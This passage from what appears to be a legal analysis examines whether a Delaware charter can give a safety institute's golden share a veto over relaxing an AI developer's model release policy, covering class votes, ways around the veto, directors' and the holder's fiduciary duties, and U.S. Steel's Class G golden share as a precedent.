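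Better wording would solve most of this. The clause could require consent to "amend, waive, suspend, replace or repeal" the policy, and also to release a model in breach of it. It could define a release as giving anyone outside the company, other than testers, access to the model. Each addition broadens the veto, however, and a board may resist the words about breach because they would give an outsider standing to sue over every careless release.

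### A policy that changes outside the charter

Section 151(a) lets the terms of shares depend on outside facts, as section 102(d) does for charter terms. In 1994, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1, Title 8, Section 151, Delaware Code* specified that facts in section 151(a) include "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation".

*Seavitt* limits this permission. N-able had a stockholder agreement with two private equity firms. Three terms of its charter were "subject to" that agreement, and N-able argued that these words made the agreement part of the charter. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that the words had no effect because the agreement's provisions were clauses in a legal document, not facts, which are things that exist or happen. If a charter could incorporate a contract, the parties could amend the charter by amending the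 contract, without the stockholder vote that section 242 requires. The parties to N-able's agreement had already amended it once, altering the investors' veto. According to JD Supra's *Chancery Decision Provides Instructive Guidance on Referencing Private Agreements in Corporate Charters*, this part of the ruling remains instructive even though companies can now put such vetoes in contracts.

The court distinguished two charters that referred to contracts. Bumble's charter gave ten votes a share to stockholders who were parties to an outside agreement, and whether a stockholder was a party was a matter of fact. In *Bicoastal* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court had upheld a share term that barred the company from redeeming stock if doing so would violate any of its contracts. Applying the term required reading the contracts, but the term depended only on whether the redemption would breach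 one of them.

The sample clause resembles the term in *Bicoastal*. The charter states the prohibition and the consent requirement, and it refers to the policy only to determine whether a new version would allow a model that the old one barred. That question has a yes-or-no answer, and the statute's list of facts includes actions by the corporation, such as a change of policy. An opponent would point out that the board writes the policy, so whenever the board tightens it, the charter forbids more without a stockholder vote. This is close to the court's concern about N-able. The argument for the clause still seems stronger, because all the operative words are in the charter, but no court has tested the clause.

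A drafter could strengthen the clause by making the veto depend on a named outside assessor's determination that a proposed change would allow a barred release. A determination by "any person or body" is a fact under the statute, so there would be less reason to treat the policy as a hidden part of the charter. The charter would need to say who replaces an assessor who resigns. Alternatively, the clause could refer to the policy as published on a fixed date, a version the board could not rewrite. But AI risks change quickly, and a policy fixed in 2026 might require outdated tests and omit important new ones. The assessor looks like the better choice for a policy that the company often revises.

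### The class vote on amendments

Once the veto is in the charter, its main protection is Section 242(b)(2), which gives the holders of a class a separate vote on any amendment that would "alter or change the powers, preferences, or special rights" of their shares for the worse, even if the charter gives them no such vote. To secure that vote, the drafter should put the veto among the terms of the Class S share and describe it as a special right of that share. If the clause appeared in a general article about how the company conducts its business, the board could argue that deleting it would change the company's obligations but not the rights of the share.

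The protection is weaker if Class S is a series of the preferred stock, as it would be if the board created it from blank-check shares. A series gets its own vote when an amendment harms that series but not the entire class. If an amendment removed the consent rights of all the preferred stock, the whole class could vote together, and the holder of one Class S share might have one vote among millions. The charter can prevent this by expressly giving the series a separate vote.

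Section 242(b)(4) might also help, because it provides that when a charter requires a greater vote than the statute does, only that greater vote can remove the requirement. The drafter cannot rely on this, because "greater" raises the same doubt as "larger" in section 102(b)(4). Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) explains that the 2026 changes to section 242 clarify the voting standard for changing the number of authorised shares. They do not affect the class vote on harmful amendments.

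### Ways around the class vote

A merger is the most obvious gap. Like Juniper, the developer could merge with a shell subsidiary, and the merger could convert the Class S share into one dollar. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, the class vote on amendments would not apply to the merger.

The wording from *Avatex* would help, but it may not be enough. The plaintiffs there accepted that they would have no class vote if a merger paid them cash. Cash may be a fair replacement for an ordinary investor's stock, but it can't replace the veto that gives a safety institute's share its only value. The charter should therefore require a vote on any merger that cancels the Class S share, whatever the holder receives for it. The drafter should make this a class vote on the merger, which Laster thought would be viable if properly drafted, rather than the kind of prior approval he doubted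 in *Moelis*.

Delaware companies can also convert into companies of another state. The Trade Desk's charter required a supermajority vote to amend or repeal certain provisions, and in 2024 the company proposed to become a Nevada corporation. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein report in *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada* that the Court of Chancery held a simple majority was enough, even though the move would replace the Delaware charter with a Nevada one. McCarter & English's *Chancery Holds Proposed Conversion from Delaware Corporation to Nevada Corporation Requires Only* explains that the supermajority requirement covered amendments under section 242, not conversions under section 266. According to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024), a charter must be explicit if it is to require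 a special vote on a conversion, merger or consolidation.

A share's own terms can also end its rights. In 2010, a majority of Omneon's preferred stockholders voted to convert preferred shares into common stock immediately before a merger. Holders of one series sued over the forced conversion, and Open Casebook's *Term Sheets* excerpts their claim. In an opinion published by the Delaware Courts, the trial judge held that the charter clearly put the conversion first, so these holders had no liquidation preference left when the merger took place. If the other preferred stockholders can convert the Class S share in the same way, they can remove the veto without amending anything.

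The developer could avoid the veto without changing the share's terms, because the sample clause restricts only "the Corporation" and "its release policy". It could transfer a finished model to a wholly owned subsidiary with a laxer policy, or none, and have the subsidiary release it. Drafters can prevent this by extending the veto to related companies. N-able's agreement required consent for actions by the company "or any of its Subsidiaries", and several of Moelis's vetoes also covered companies under common control. A court would probably notice that the sample clause has no such wording.

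A second paragraph in the charter could close most of these gaps:

> Without the same consent, the Corporation shall not allow a subsidiary to release a model that the release policy bars. No amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or other transaction shall remove this right, or cancel, redeem or exchange the Class S share, unless the holder approves it by a separate class vote or receives a share with the same right in the resulting company.

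The last condition matters to investors because without it, the Class S holder could block any sale of the company that cancelled the share and demand payment for its approval. The condition lets a buyer go ahead as long as it accepts the veto, although some buyers will offer less for a company that has one.

The paragraph would not stop the developer from licensing a model to an independent company that then releases it. The holder might argue that such a deal breached the duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract, or that the directors breached their fiduciary duties by arranging it. *Avatex* and *Benchmark* leave both arguments open, because each court ruled only on what the charter's words covered.

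## What directors and the veto holder owe when consent is refused

Suppose the sample clause is valid and a non-profit safety institute holds the Class S share. The developer's release policy forbids releasing any model that outside testers can get to help with a biological weapon. The testers have broken the newest model's safeguards, but it took three specialists six weeks. A rival already sells a similar model. All seven directors conclude that relaxing the policy would be best for the company and vote to allow a release when breaking the safeguards takes that much skilled work. The institute refuses its consent.

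If the share price falls, the common stockholders could sue the directors, claiming they damaged the business by obeying the clause, or the institute, claiming it damaged the business by refusing consent.

### Obeying the clause

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try, in good faith and on an informed basis, to increase its long-term value for the stockholders. In *In re Trados* (2013), Laster explained how that duty fits with one class's special rights. Trados's board sold the software company in 2005. The preferred stockholders were entitled to be paid first and received about $49 million, while the common stockholders got nothing. Marc Christen, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued the directors, most of whom were not independent.

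Laster treated the special rights of preferred stock as contractual. A board must honour those rights, but it owes preferred holders no fiduciary duty over them, and where it has a choice it should generally prefer the common stockholders' interests. Christen still lost, because the common stock had no value before the sale. On this reasoning, directors do not breach their duties by obeying a valid charter limit, but they must still pursue the common stockholders' interests by means that the charter allows.

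The directors in *Hsu v. ODN Holding* (2017) went further, arguing that they had made no decision a court could review because the company had to honour an investor's right. ODN's charter let that investor, the private equity firm Oak Hill, demand from February 2013 that the company buy back its preferred stock for $150 million. The company sold businesses and saved cash, then paid Oak Hill $45 million in 2013 and $40 million in 2014. ODN's annual revenue fell from $141 million in 2011 to $11 million in 2015. Frederick Hsu's trust, which held common stock, sued.

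Laster accepted that fiduciary status does not give directors "Houdini-like powers" to escape valid contracts, but they still have to choose among the company's options "in a world where the contract is binding". He let the case continue because the directors had allegedly sold businesses for Oak Hill's benefit before the company owed it anything. According to JD Supra, Hsu's trust lost in May 2020, when the court found after a trial that no one had breached their duties by saving cash for the buyback instead of investing in growth.

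The doctrine of efficient breach could undermine the institute's veto. It holds that a party may break a contract and pay damages if that costs less than performing it. In *ODN*, Laster wrote that directors who keep a contract when breaking it would be worth more could, in theory, face a claim for breach of duty. Because the institute's damages would be tiny, this reasoning might require the directors to relax the policy and pay the damages.

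If the veto is in the charter, directors probably can't relax the policy without consent just because they judge the breach to be worth its cost. Delaware courts test a corporate act first for legal power and then for fairness. The cost of a breach matters only to fairness, and relaxing the policy without consent fails the test of legal power. Directors who did it knowingly would also struggle to show good faith. *ODN* doesn't settle the point, because Oak Hill's charter right in that case was a right to money, for which damages are a natural substitute.

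The argument is stronger against a veto in a stockholder agreement, where the directors would be breaching a contract rather than the charter. They could probably still honor the veto safely, since Laster expected the business judgment rule to defeat most claims of this kind. Under that rule, a court presumes that directors were well informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. But the rule might also protect them if they chose to breach the agreement.

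### The choices that remain

A refusal blocks only the proposed change, and the directors must still manage the rest of the business. They can pay for stronger safeguards until the testers fail to get past them, offer the institute a narrower change, or put the money into products that the policy allows. If they think their change merely clarifies the policy, they can ask a court to rule that it does. A board that did nothing and blamed the clause would find little support in *ODN*, because a binding right does not excuse directors from considering the alternatives.

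*ODN* also creates a risk for directors who are too friendly to the institute. If they cancelled promising work on safeguards to keep the model barred, the common stockholders could allege that they had served the veto holder instead of the company. The claim would be harder to plead than Hsu's, because an institute with one share has much less to offer than Oak Hill had. Oak Hill owned a majority of ODN's common stock and had its own representatives on the board, and three officers earned bonuses of $587,184 each once the buybacks passed $75 million.

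Laster wrote in *Trados* that a board owes preferred stockholders no fiduciary duty when it considers an action that might "trigger or circumvent" their contractual rights. If the clause doesn't cover a licence to an independent company, for example, the directors may use that gap, and they have a reason to look for one if they are convinced that the old policy is ruining the business. The institute would then have little more than the implied duty of good faith to rely on.

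Directors of an ordinary corporation who declined to use the gap because they feared for the public would need to connect that fear to the stockholders' long-term interests. They could easily do so if a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but harm that never affected the company would not count. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), an investor asked the Court of Chancery to change this approach so that Meta's directors would have to consider harm to the other companies in diversified stockholders' portfolios. The court declined. It listed charter limits on corporate or director power under section 102(b)(1) among the alternatives open to investors, and the sample clause contains this kind of provision.

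### The institute's freedom to refuse

*The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (Pollman and Will, 2025) explains that stockholders generally owe no fiduciary duties to the corporation or to each other. Controlling stockholders are the exception, but they owe duties only in limited circumstances.

*In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024) arose after a board committee planned to liquidate part of the business. Edward Lampert, who held a majority of the votes, stopped the plan by changing the bylaws and removing directors. The plaintiffs argued that a stockholder wrongs the company whenever he uses his votes to block a business decision that belongs to the board. The Court of Chancery rejected that rule and found Lampert's intervention reasonable, but held him liable for the unfair buyout that followed.

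Laster concluded from nearly a century of cases that a controller owes no enforceable duty when it declines to vote or votes against a change to the status quo. When it votes for a change, it must not harm the company or the minority knowingly or through gross negligence. The Delaware Supreme Court had come close to this rule in *Thorpe v. CERBCO* (1996), where the controlling stockholders could veto a sale of assets that would have transformed the company, but breached their duties by interfering with the board's negotiations.

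If a majority stockholder may refuse a change that the board thinks best for everyone, the holder of one share should be free to refuse it too. The institute's refusal keeps in place a policy that the company adopted. The institute's motives should not matter, because the Delaware Supreme Court allows stockholders who owe no duty to others to vote for profit or from "whim or caprice".

These decisions concern ordinary voting rights, but the institute has a special one. *The Distinctive Fiduciary Duties That Stockholder Controllers Owe* (Laster, 2024) proposes that controllers should also be free to use contractual rights to defend the status quo. An older decision it cites, *Superior Vision v. ReliaStar* (2006), is closer to the institute's position. The court there refused to put a fiduciary limit on a specific, fairly negotiated blocking right, because the limit would have stopped the holder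 from considering only its own interests.

The status quo is harder to identify for a release policy than for a merger. The institute would say it is the policy, which has not changed. The stockholders might say it is a company that releases a new model every few months, and that the refusal ended it. Their argument would be strongest if better testing methods had made every new model fail. It still seems weaker than the institute's, because a court would have to ignore the one thing the clause protects, but no court has addressed a veto whose effect grows as testing improves.

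Blocking rights can help support a finding that their holder controls the company if other facts, such as a large block of votes or seats on the board, also indicate control. An institute with one share and no power over board elections would also fall outside the definition of a controlling stockholder that the legislature added to the DGCL in March 2025. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025), in *Contract Rights and Control*, criticise that definition because it is based on power over the board's make-up and omits contracts that displace the board directly. They would also treat a stockholder as a controller if its contractual rights let it displace the board's authority over the action in dispute.

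Read broadly, that test might cover the institute, which has the final say on relaxing the policy. But Fisch and Davidoff Solomon tie the duties to cases where the holder gains a quantifiable benefit at the other stockholders' expense. The institute gains no such benefit by refusing. A holder that also owned a tenth of the rival developer would gain a great deal, and under the ordinary rule it could probably still refuse. The charter should therefore bar competitors and their investors from holding the share and require the holder to give a safety reason for any refusal.

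### Does a veto carry the board's duties with it?

The stockholders' best argument against the institute is that, under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, the board's "powers and duties" move together to anyone a charter names. They would argue that the charter transferred the final decision on relaxing the policy from the board to the institute, so the institute also took on the duties of care and loyalty and may refuse only when refusal serves the company.

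They could cite Laster's view in *Moelis* that rewriting the founder's approval rights as vetoes would have changed nothing, and the judge's view in *Pace Industries* that the holder of the bankruptcy veto would owe fiduciary duties.

The institute has the better argument. It cannot adopt a policy, change one or release a model, so it exercises none of the powers that the board had. The charter has narrowed the board's power without giving it to anyone else, which Strine accepted as possible in *Jones Apparel*. Delaware courts do not treat preferred stockholders as directors merely because they can veto a merger. And when the legislature wanted stockholders to bear directors' liabilities, it said so, as it did for close corporations in section 351 of the Delaware Code (2020). The founder's rights in *Moelis* were far broader, and Laster was deciding whether they were valid, not what Moelis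 owed when he used them.

The answer could change if the charter gave the institute more than a veto.

| What the charter gives the holder | What the holder can make the company do | Would directors' duties follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to any relaxation of the policy | Nothing; the existing policy continues | Probably not |
| Consent to every release | Nothing, but no new model reaches customers without it | Arguable |
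| The decision whether a model passes the policy's tests | Release the model or hold it back | Likely, for that decision |
| The power to write the policy | Adopt new tests and pay for them | Likely |

What the veto holder owes depends on its conduct as well as its rights. In *Sears Hometown*, Laster distinguished a controller who votes as a stockholder from one who uses influence over directors and managers to make the company act. The second has "effectively moved into the boardroom" and owes a director's duties. If the institute offers to consent on the condition that the developer doubles its testing budget, the board can still say no, so this looks like ordinary bargaining. If the institute's staff began giving the developer's engineers daily instructions, and the engineers obeyed because they feared another refusal, a court could more easily find that the institute was helping to run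 the company.

A drafter might want to add that the holder owes no fiduciary duties. That would help show what the parties meant, but if section 141(a) did impose duties, the charter probably could not waive them, for the reasons Laster gave in *Rich*. Section 102(b)(7) is more reliable protection. It covers people who exercise board powers under section 141(a), so the charter can protect the institute from paying damages for careless refusals, though not for disloyal ones.

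### What the veto does not reach

The institute can stop the board from rewriting the policy, but it can't make the company follow the policy. The policy might require outside testing without stating how much. The company could replace the three specialists with one generalist and give that person two days. The model would pass, and the board wouldn't need the institute's consent. A veto over changes also gives the institute no say over the testing budget, the choice of testers or the staff who read their reports.

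The institute also can't rely on the veto to learn when something has gone wrong. Hsu's trust held stock in ODN, yet Hsu learned of the September 2014 buyback only in December 2015, when he received the previous year's accounts. As a stockholder, the institute can ask to inspect the company's books for a proper purpose under section 220 of the DGCL. But since 2025 that section has mostly covered formal records, such as board minutes and papers given to the directors, so the institute usually couldn't get records of a failed test that managers never reported to the board.

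The directors' duty of oversight requires a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. This gives a little protection, since the directors of an AI developer could hardly ignore repeated warnings about a dangerous model. But courts rarely hold directors liable for poor oversight, and breaching the company's own policy does not necessarily break the law. Laster notes that even a controlling stockholder does not appear to owe a duty of oversight, so the institute probably does not owe one either.

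The charter could fill part of this gap by requiring the company to send the institute each test report before a release and report any departure from the policy within, say, five days. These terms would add little to the board's burden. A guaranteed testing budget would be more intrusive because it would limit how the board can spend the company's money.

### Silence, stalemate and emergencies

The sample clause requires "prior written consent" and sets no deadline, so silence has the same effect as refusal. The institute might be silent because it has lost its only biologist or because it is waiting for the rival's model to cause trouble. Under the rule in *Sears Hometown*, even a controller has no enforceable duty to vote, so the directors could not easily force an answer. The charter could treat silence as consent after fourteen days, but a company could exploit that by sending a very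 long proposal just before a holiday. A fairer version would start the period only when the holder has the test results and would allow one short extension.

A refusal can also lead to a stalemate that neither side can end, leaving the old policy in place. Section 226 lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian when directors are too divided to act or stockholders cannot elect a board. It probably does not apply here, because the directors agree with each other and the stockholders can elect a board.

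Delaware law allows a charter to provide a tie-breaker. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter that did this. Two families each controlled half of the company's votes, and the holder of a third class, consisting of one share, elected a fifth director to break deadlocks. The Class S share, by contrast, can cause a deadlock. If the developer's charter sent disputes to an independent expert, the expert would be deciding whether to relax the policy, and the argument that duties follow power would be stronger against the expert than against the institute. Letting the expert choose one more director, as in *Lehrman*, would not help, because all seven directors already agree.

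Emergencies are harder. The directors can tighten the policy or withdraw a model within the hour without anyone's consent. But suppose attackers find a flaw in a model already on sale, and engineers have a corrected version that the policy bars them from releasing until it has been tested for two weeks. Withdrawing the old model would protect the public but cut off every customer. The directors have no implied right to override the clause, because *ODN* confirms that Delaware law reads no automatic fiduciary exception into a binding contract, and a charter limit should be at least as firm.

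The charter could include an express exception, but a broadly worded one could destroy the veto. If the sample clause had a fiduciary out like the one in the *Goosehead* settlement, the directors in this dispute could probably relax the policy at once, because they already believe the company's interests require it. A narrower exception could allow a corrected model that is no more capable than the one it replaces, and require the company to withdraw it if the institute has not consented within fourteen days.

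### If the developer is a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of the DGCL requires the board of a PBC to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The seven directors would therefore have to consider the people whom a biological weapon might kill, whether or not their deaths would cost the company money. The directors might still vote to relax the policy, for example because they expect the model to speed up vaccine research.

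The clause would bind the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) in the same way, but they would have more freedom in how they respond to a refusal. If the clause left a gap, they could decline to use it even if their only reason was to benefit the public, and the stockholders would have little ground for complaint. Under section 365, a decision about how to balance stockholders' interests with the public's satisfies a director's duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that every person of sound judgement would reject.

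That leniency also protects directors who favour release, so the balancing duty is a poor substitute for the veto. Two careful boards could look at the same test results and reach opposite decisions, both lawful. Section 365 gives the affected public no right to sue. Under section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the smaller of 2% and $2 million worth. One Class S share would not be enough, although the institute could still sue to enforce its own veto. (OpenAI's charter goes further than section 365 and requires directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions.)

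PBC status could also help the institute if a court decided that the board's duties had passed to it with the veto. In an ordinary corporation, the institute would then have to justify each refusal by the stockholders' long-term interests, which would defeat much of the reason for choosing a safety institute. In a PBC, it would presumably owe the balancing duty instead and could refuse because the model was too dangerous to the public.

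## An operational veto in force: the U.S. Steel golden share

The United States Steel Corporation, a Delaware company, has had an operational veto in its charter since June 2025. It may not close most of its plants, cut base salaries or delay a large investment programme without written consent from President Trump or the federal government. The veto came with a golden share, a share with little or no economic value that gives its holder special powers over the company.

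### How the government got a share

Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $55 a share. The United Steelworkers union, Joe Biden and Donald Trump all opposed the sale. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, found a threat to national security but could not agree on a remedy. Biden then blocked the deal in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review in April, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*.

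On June 13, Trump made the ban conditional. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign a national security agreement with the government and "remain in compliance thereafter". The companies have described parts of this agreement but not published it. The agreement provided for U.S. Steel to issue one share of Class G preferred stock. Relying on media reports, the law firm Cravath says that the government cannot sell or transfer the share and that it confers no economic benefit. The deal closed on June 18, and U.S. Steel became a wholly owned subsidiary of Nippon Steel North America.

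### What needs written consent

U.S. Steel's June 2025 charter was its Fifth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the veto, which filled the first section of Article VI and had ten lettered items. The table condenses the items and splits two that cover more than one subject.

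| What needs written consent | End date | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or waiving any charter term, with an exception set out in the national security agreement | None | Structural |
| Changing the company's name, or moving its legal home outside the United States | None | Structural |
| Accepting direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from commercial loans and research in Japan | None | Partly operational |
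| Making a material acquisition of an American business that competes with the company or its suppliers | None | Partly operational |
| Moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh | None | **Operational** |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the capital investments listed in a schedule to the charter | None | **Operational** |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City Works in Illinois | June 18, 2027 | **Operational** |
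| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | June 18, 2035 | **Operational** |
| Failing to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions | None | **Operational** |
| Selling steel for less than 85% of a published price index, averaged over six months | None | **Operational** |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | June 18, 2030 | **Operational** |
| Materially changing the strategy for sourcing raw materials and steel in the United States | None | **Operational** |

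The price floor restricts a more routine business decision than any veto on Ken Moelis's list. He could block his bank's annual budget, but not the fee it charged a client.

The item on trade actions goes further than a veto because it lets the government make the company act. If the Treasury and Commerce departments recommend that U.S. Steel seek duties on cheap imports, the company must do so unless it obtains consent to refuse. The safety institute with the Class S share can only keep an existing policy in place. An argument that the board's duties pass to the government along with its powers would be stronger for this item than for the other items.

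The sourcing item, by contrast, restricts very little. It exempts changes "intended to benefit the Corporation, its operations or customers", and a board could say that of almost any change. A release-policy veto with a similar exception would be nearly useless, because directors who want to relax the policy will usually believe that doing so benefits the company.

Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) lists the transfer of production or jobs outside the United States among the matters subject to veto, but Article VI of the June text had no separate item for this. Closing an American plant to move its work abroad would have needed consent, but moving only part of its work abroad and keeping the plant open might not have. The unpublished agreement may contain the broader restriction.

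### How the drafters handled the usual gaps

Article VI forbade the listed acts "either directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". These words closely resemble the language that protected the preferred stockholders in *Avatex*. They should prevent Nippon from removing the veto through a merger with a shell company, the method Juniper used against Benchmark.

Under the first item on the list, U.S. Steel needs consent to amend any part of its charter, so its parent cannot remove Trump's name without that consent. The item also covers waivers of charter terms, whereas the sample clause does not mention waivers of the release policy.

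The charter also provides that any act taken without the required consent is "null and void ab initio, ultra vires and of no force or effect". *Ab initio* means from the beginning, and *ultra vires* means beyond the corporation's powers. It is uncertain whether a Delaware court would accept this. Under the test in *Moelis*, closing a plant without consent might be only voidable, because U.S. Steel can lawfully close one with consent. The government would reply that the parties expressly agreed to make such acts void. But the term "ultra vires" could hurt the government's case if U.S. Steel sold a plant without consent, because the buyer could then defend the sale under section 124 of the DGCL.

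The exception for charter amendments "contemplated by Article XII of the NSA" (the national security agreement) looks like the weakest part of the drafting. That article is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which amendments are exempt. If a court disregarded the exception, as the Court of Chancery disregarded the references to a private agreement in *Seavitt*, U.S. Steel might need consent even for amendments the parties had agreed to exempt. The veto would probably survive, because the charter itself lists the restricted acts.

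Several items use tests that an outsider can check, such as a named plant, a date or 85% of a published index. Such tests are harder to write for AI safety because no public index measures how dangerous a model is. A charter could come closer by requiring the share class's consent to release any model whose safeguards a team of three specialists can break within eight weeks. But that threshold would soon be out of date, and the company would still choose the specialists.

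### Who gives the consent

While Trump is president, the company needs the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments, the "CMAs" that monitor the agreement for CFIUS.

When the Associated Press asked why the text names Trump, the White House replied that the share belongs to "whoever the president is". An official told CNBC that future presidents could hold the veto themselves or designate someone else, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). The June text supports neither statement, because it gives later presidents no role. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who once served on CFIUS, told CNBC that the difference is arguably one of appearance, since both departments work for the president.

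Whether a department or the president holds the veto matters more to a company that needs a quick answer. A department has staff who can review a request while its head is away, but a president who keeps the decision personally may take weeks to look at a change in steel sourcing. The charter reduces this problem by allowing a designee. The sample clause doesn't provide for one, so if the safety institute lost its director, the developer could have no one clearly entitled to sign.

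### Granite City

In August 2025, members of Congress from steel-producing districts wrote to Trump to complain about a "lack of clarity" over how the golden share would work in practice (Office of Rep. Mrvan, 2025). A dispute over the Granite City Works arose the next month.

U.S. Steel had idled Granite City's two blast furnaces in 2019 and 2023, so the plant no longer made its own steel, but it still processed slabs from elsewhere into rolled sheet. In early September 2025, the company said it would stop processing slabs there and concentrate on its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

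Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told U.S. Steel that Trump would use his golden share authority. According to Fortune (2025), he also called the plan to pay workers at an idle plant "nonsense". On September 19, the company reversed course and said it would supply slabs to Granite City "indefinitely". It said it had found a solution but did not explain it, and it declined to discuss the government's role in the decision.

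Accounts differ on whether the government used its veto. *Tools of Statecraft* says the government exercised its right to veto plant closures. The White House said only that the administration had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". That wording fits the known events better, since neither side mentioned a request for consent or a written refusal.

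The distinction matters less under this charter because nobody has to cast a veto. If the plan amounted to idling the plant, U.S. Steel needed written consent before acting, so the government could block the plan by not responding. Lutnick's warning made clear that the government considered the plan covered and would not consent.

It is harder to say whether the charter covered the halt. The company could have argued that a plant with a full payroll had not closed, or that the halt was a "Temporary Idling", which the charter exempts. The union accused U.S. Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while the company insisted that it was complying fully. Within three months of signing, the parties appear to have disagreed about the word "idle", even though it is more concrete than "relax".

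The episode shows that a consent right over an operational decision can change what a company does without a lawsuit. A safety institute could not count on the same result, because it could only go to court. Trump could back his warning with the national security agreement and the June order, which made the whole purchase depend on compliance, and U.S. Steel also relies on federal trade policy to limit imports.

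The protection for Granite City is also brief. Under the June 2025 charter, U.S. Steel can close the plant without anyone's consent starting June 18, 2027. An end date makes a veto easier for a buyer to accept, since it limits how long the buyer must run a plant it does not want. An end date would suit an AI release policy less well, because the risks from AI models may have grown by the time the veto expires.

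### The designee, the director and the union talks

Trump delegated his power over consents two months after the Granite City dispute. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated November 20, he designated William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, to exercise the authorities in "Article IV(B) Section 7" of the company's charter. He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board seat that the Class G share controls. Each man keeps his role as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

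The letter cites a newer charter, the Sixth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation. In the June charter, the veto provision was in Article VI and named Trump and the agencies without mentioning the share. The newer charter puts the designee's authorities in the same part of Article IV as the Class G holder's right to elect a director, so the company seems to have moved the veto into the terms of the share. If it did, the holder should have a class vote under section 242(b)(2) on any amendment that would weaken the veto, in addition to the consent the charter already required.

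The board seat gives the government a director who receives the board's papers and can ask questions, which the sample clause doesn't give the safety institute. But Shapiro owes duties to the company as a director, so he could not simply act as the government's agent. An AI developer could also pair the Class S share with a board seat, though a court might then be more willing to find that the institute had control.

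No later refusal of consent seems to have become public, but the veto affected the company's talks with the United Steelworkers in 2026. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article reprinted by Portside, quotes the law professor Alvin Velazquez as saying that the share gave the union leverage on subjects that are normally hard to bargain over. The union entered the talks with some job protections already in place, but the share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants, which had been one of the union's main fears. Labour experts thought the company might resist higher wages because it had less freedom to change its investments if the economy weakened.

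Thomas Lenz, a lawyer who represents employers, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* that managers might lack the authority to make a binding labor deal if the government could veto it afterwards. U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers did reach a tentative four-year agreement covering about 11,200 workers, which the company announced on November 19 in *U. S. Steel and United Steelworkers Reach Tentative Agreement* (2026).

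The workers benefit from the veto but do not control it. If the president let a plant close, the charter would give the union no right to object. Velazquez called the share a "wild card" in the hands of a president who is not committed to unions. The public would depend on a safety institute in the same way, because only the institute could consent to relaxing the safety policy.

### Critics and defenders

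Many critics object to giving this power to a politician. David McCall, then the union's president, said Trump had assumed "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Techdirt argues that the arrangement is worse than nationalisation because the charter names one man instead of a government agency. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it is "not normal" for the government to receive shares in the companies it reviews. Others fear that the veto will be misused or that foreign investment will fall. These objections concern the holder and its motives, and would be much weaker against a non-profit institute.

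*Tools of Statecraft* defends the share on legal and policy grounds. Its legal argument relies on section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the federal law under which CFIUS operates. It lets the government "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce" conditions on a purchase that threatens national security, and courts cannot review the president's finding that a threat exists. A company can still bring some constitutional claims. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the parties must receive notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. *Tools of Statecraft* finds no sign that the government denied U.S. Steel any of these.

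The article's policy argument is that a consent right is more flexible than a fixed condition. A rule against closing plants applies even after a plant becomes useless, whereas a company that needs consent can explain why circumstances have changed. This is also a good reason to prefer the sample clause to a charter that fixes the release policy, since the developer can ask the institute to consent to dropping an obsolete test.

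The defence goes too far in suggesting that a golden share obliges the company to "act loyally in the interest of the government-as-stockholder". Under *Trados*, U.S. Steel's directors must honour the veto by obtaining consent before closing a protected plant, but they do not have to run the rest of the business for the government's benefit.

### What an untested charter proves

U.S. Steel's charter shows that lawyers can write a veto over operational decisions in some detail, that a large Delaware corporation can file it, and that the company may change its plans because of it. The charter is also some evidence that lawyers thought the terms were lawful, since Nippon was paying nearly $15 billion and had good reason to check.

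The U.S. Steel golden share is weak evidence of what a Delaware court would decide. No court appears to have ruled on the veto, and companies sometimes file charter terms that turn out to be invalid, as in *VAALCO*.

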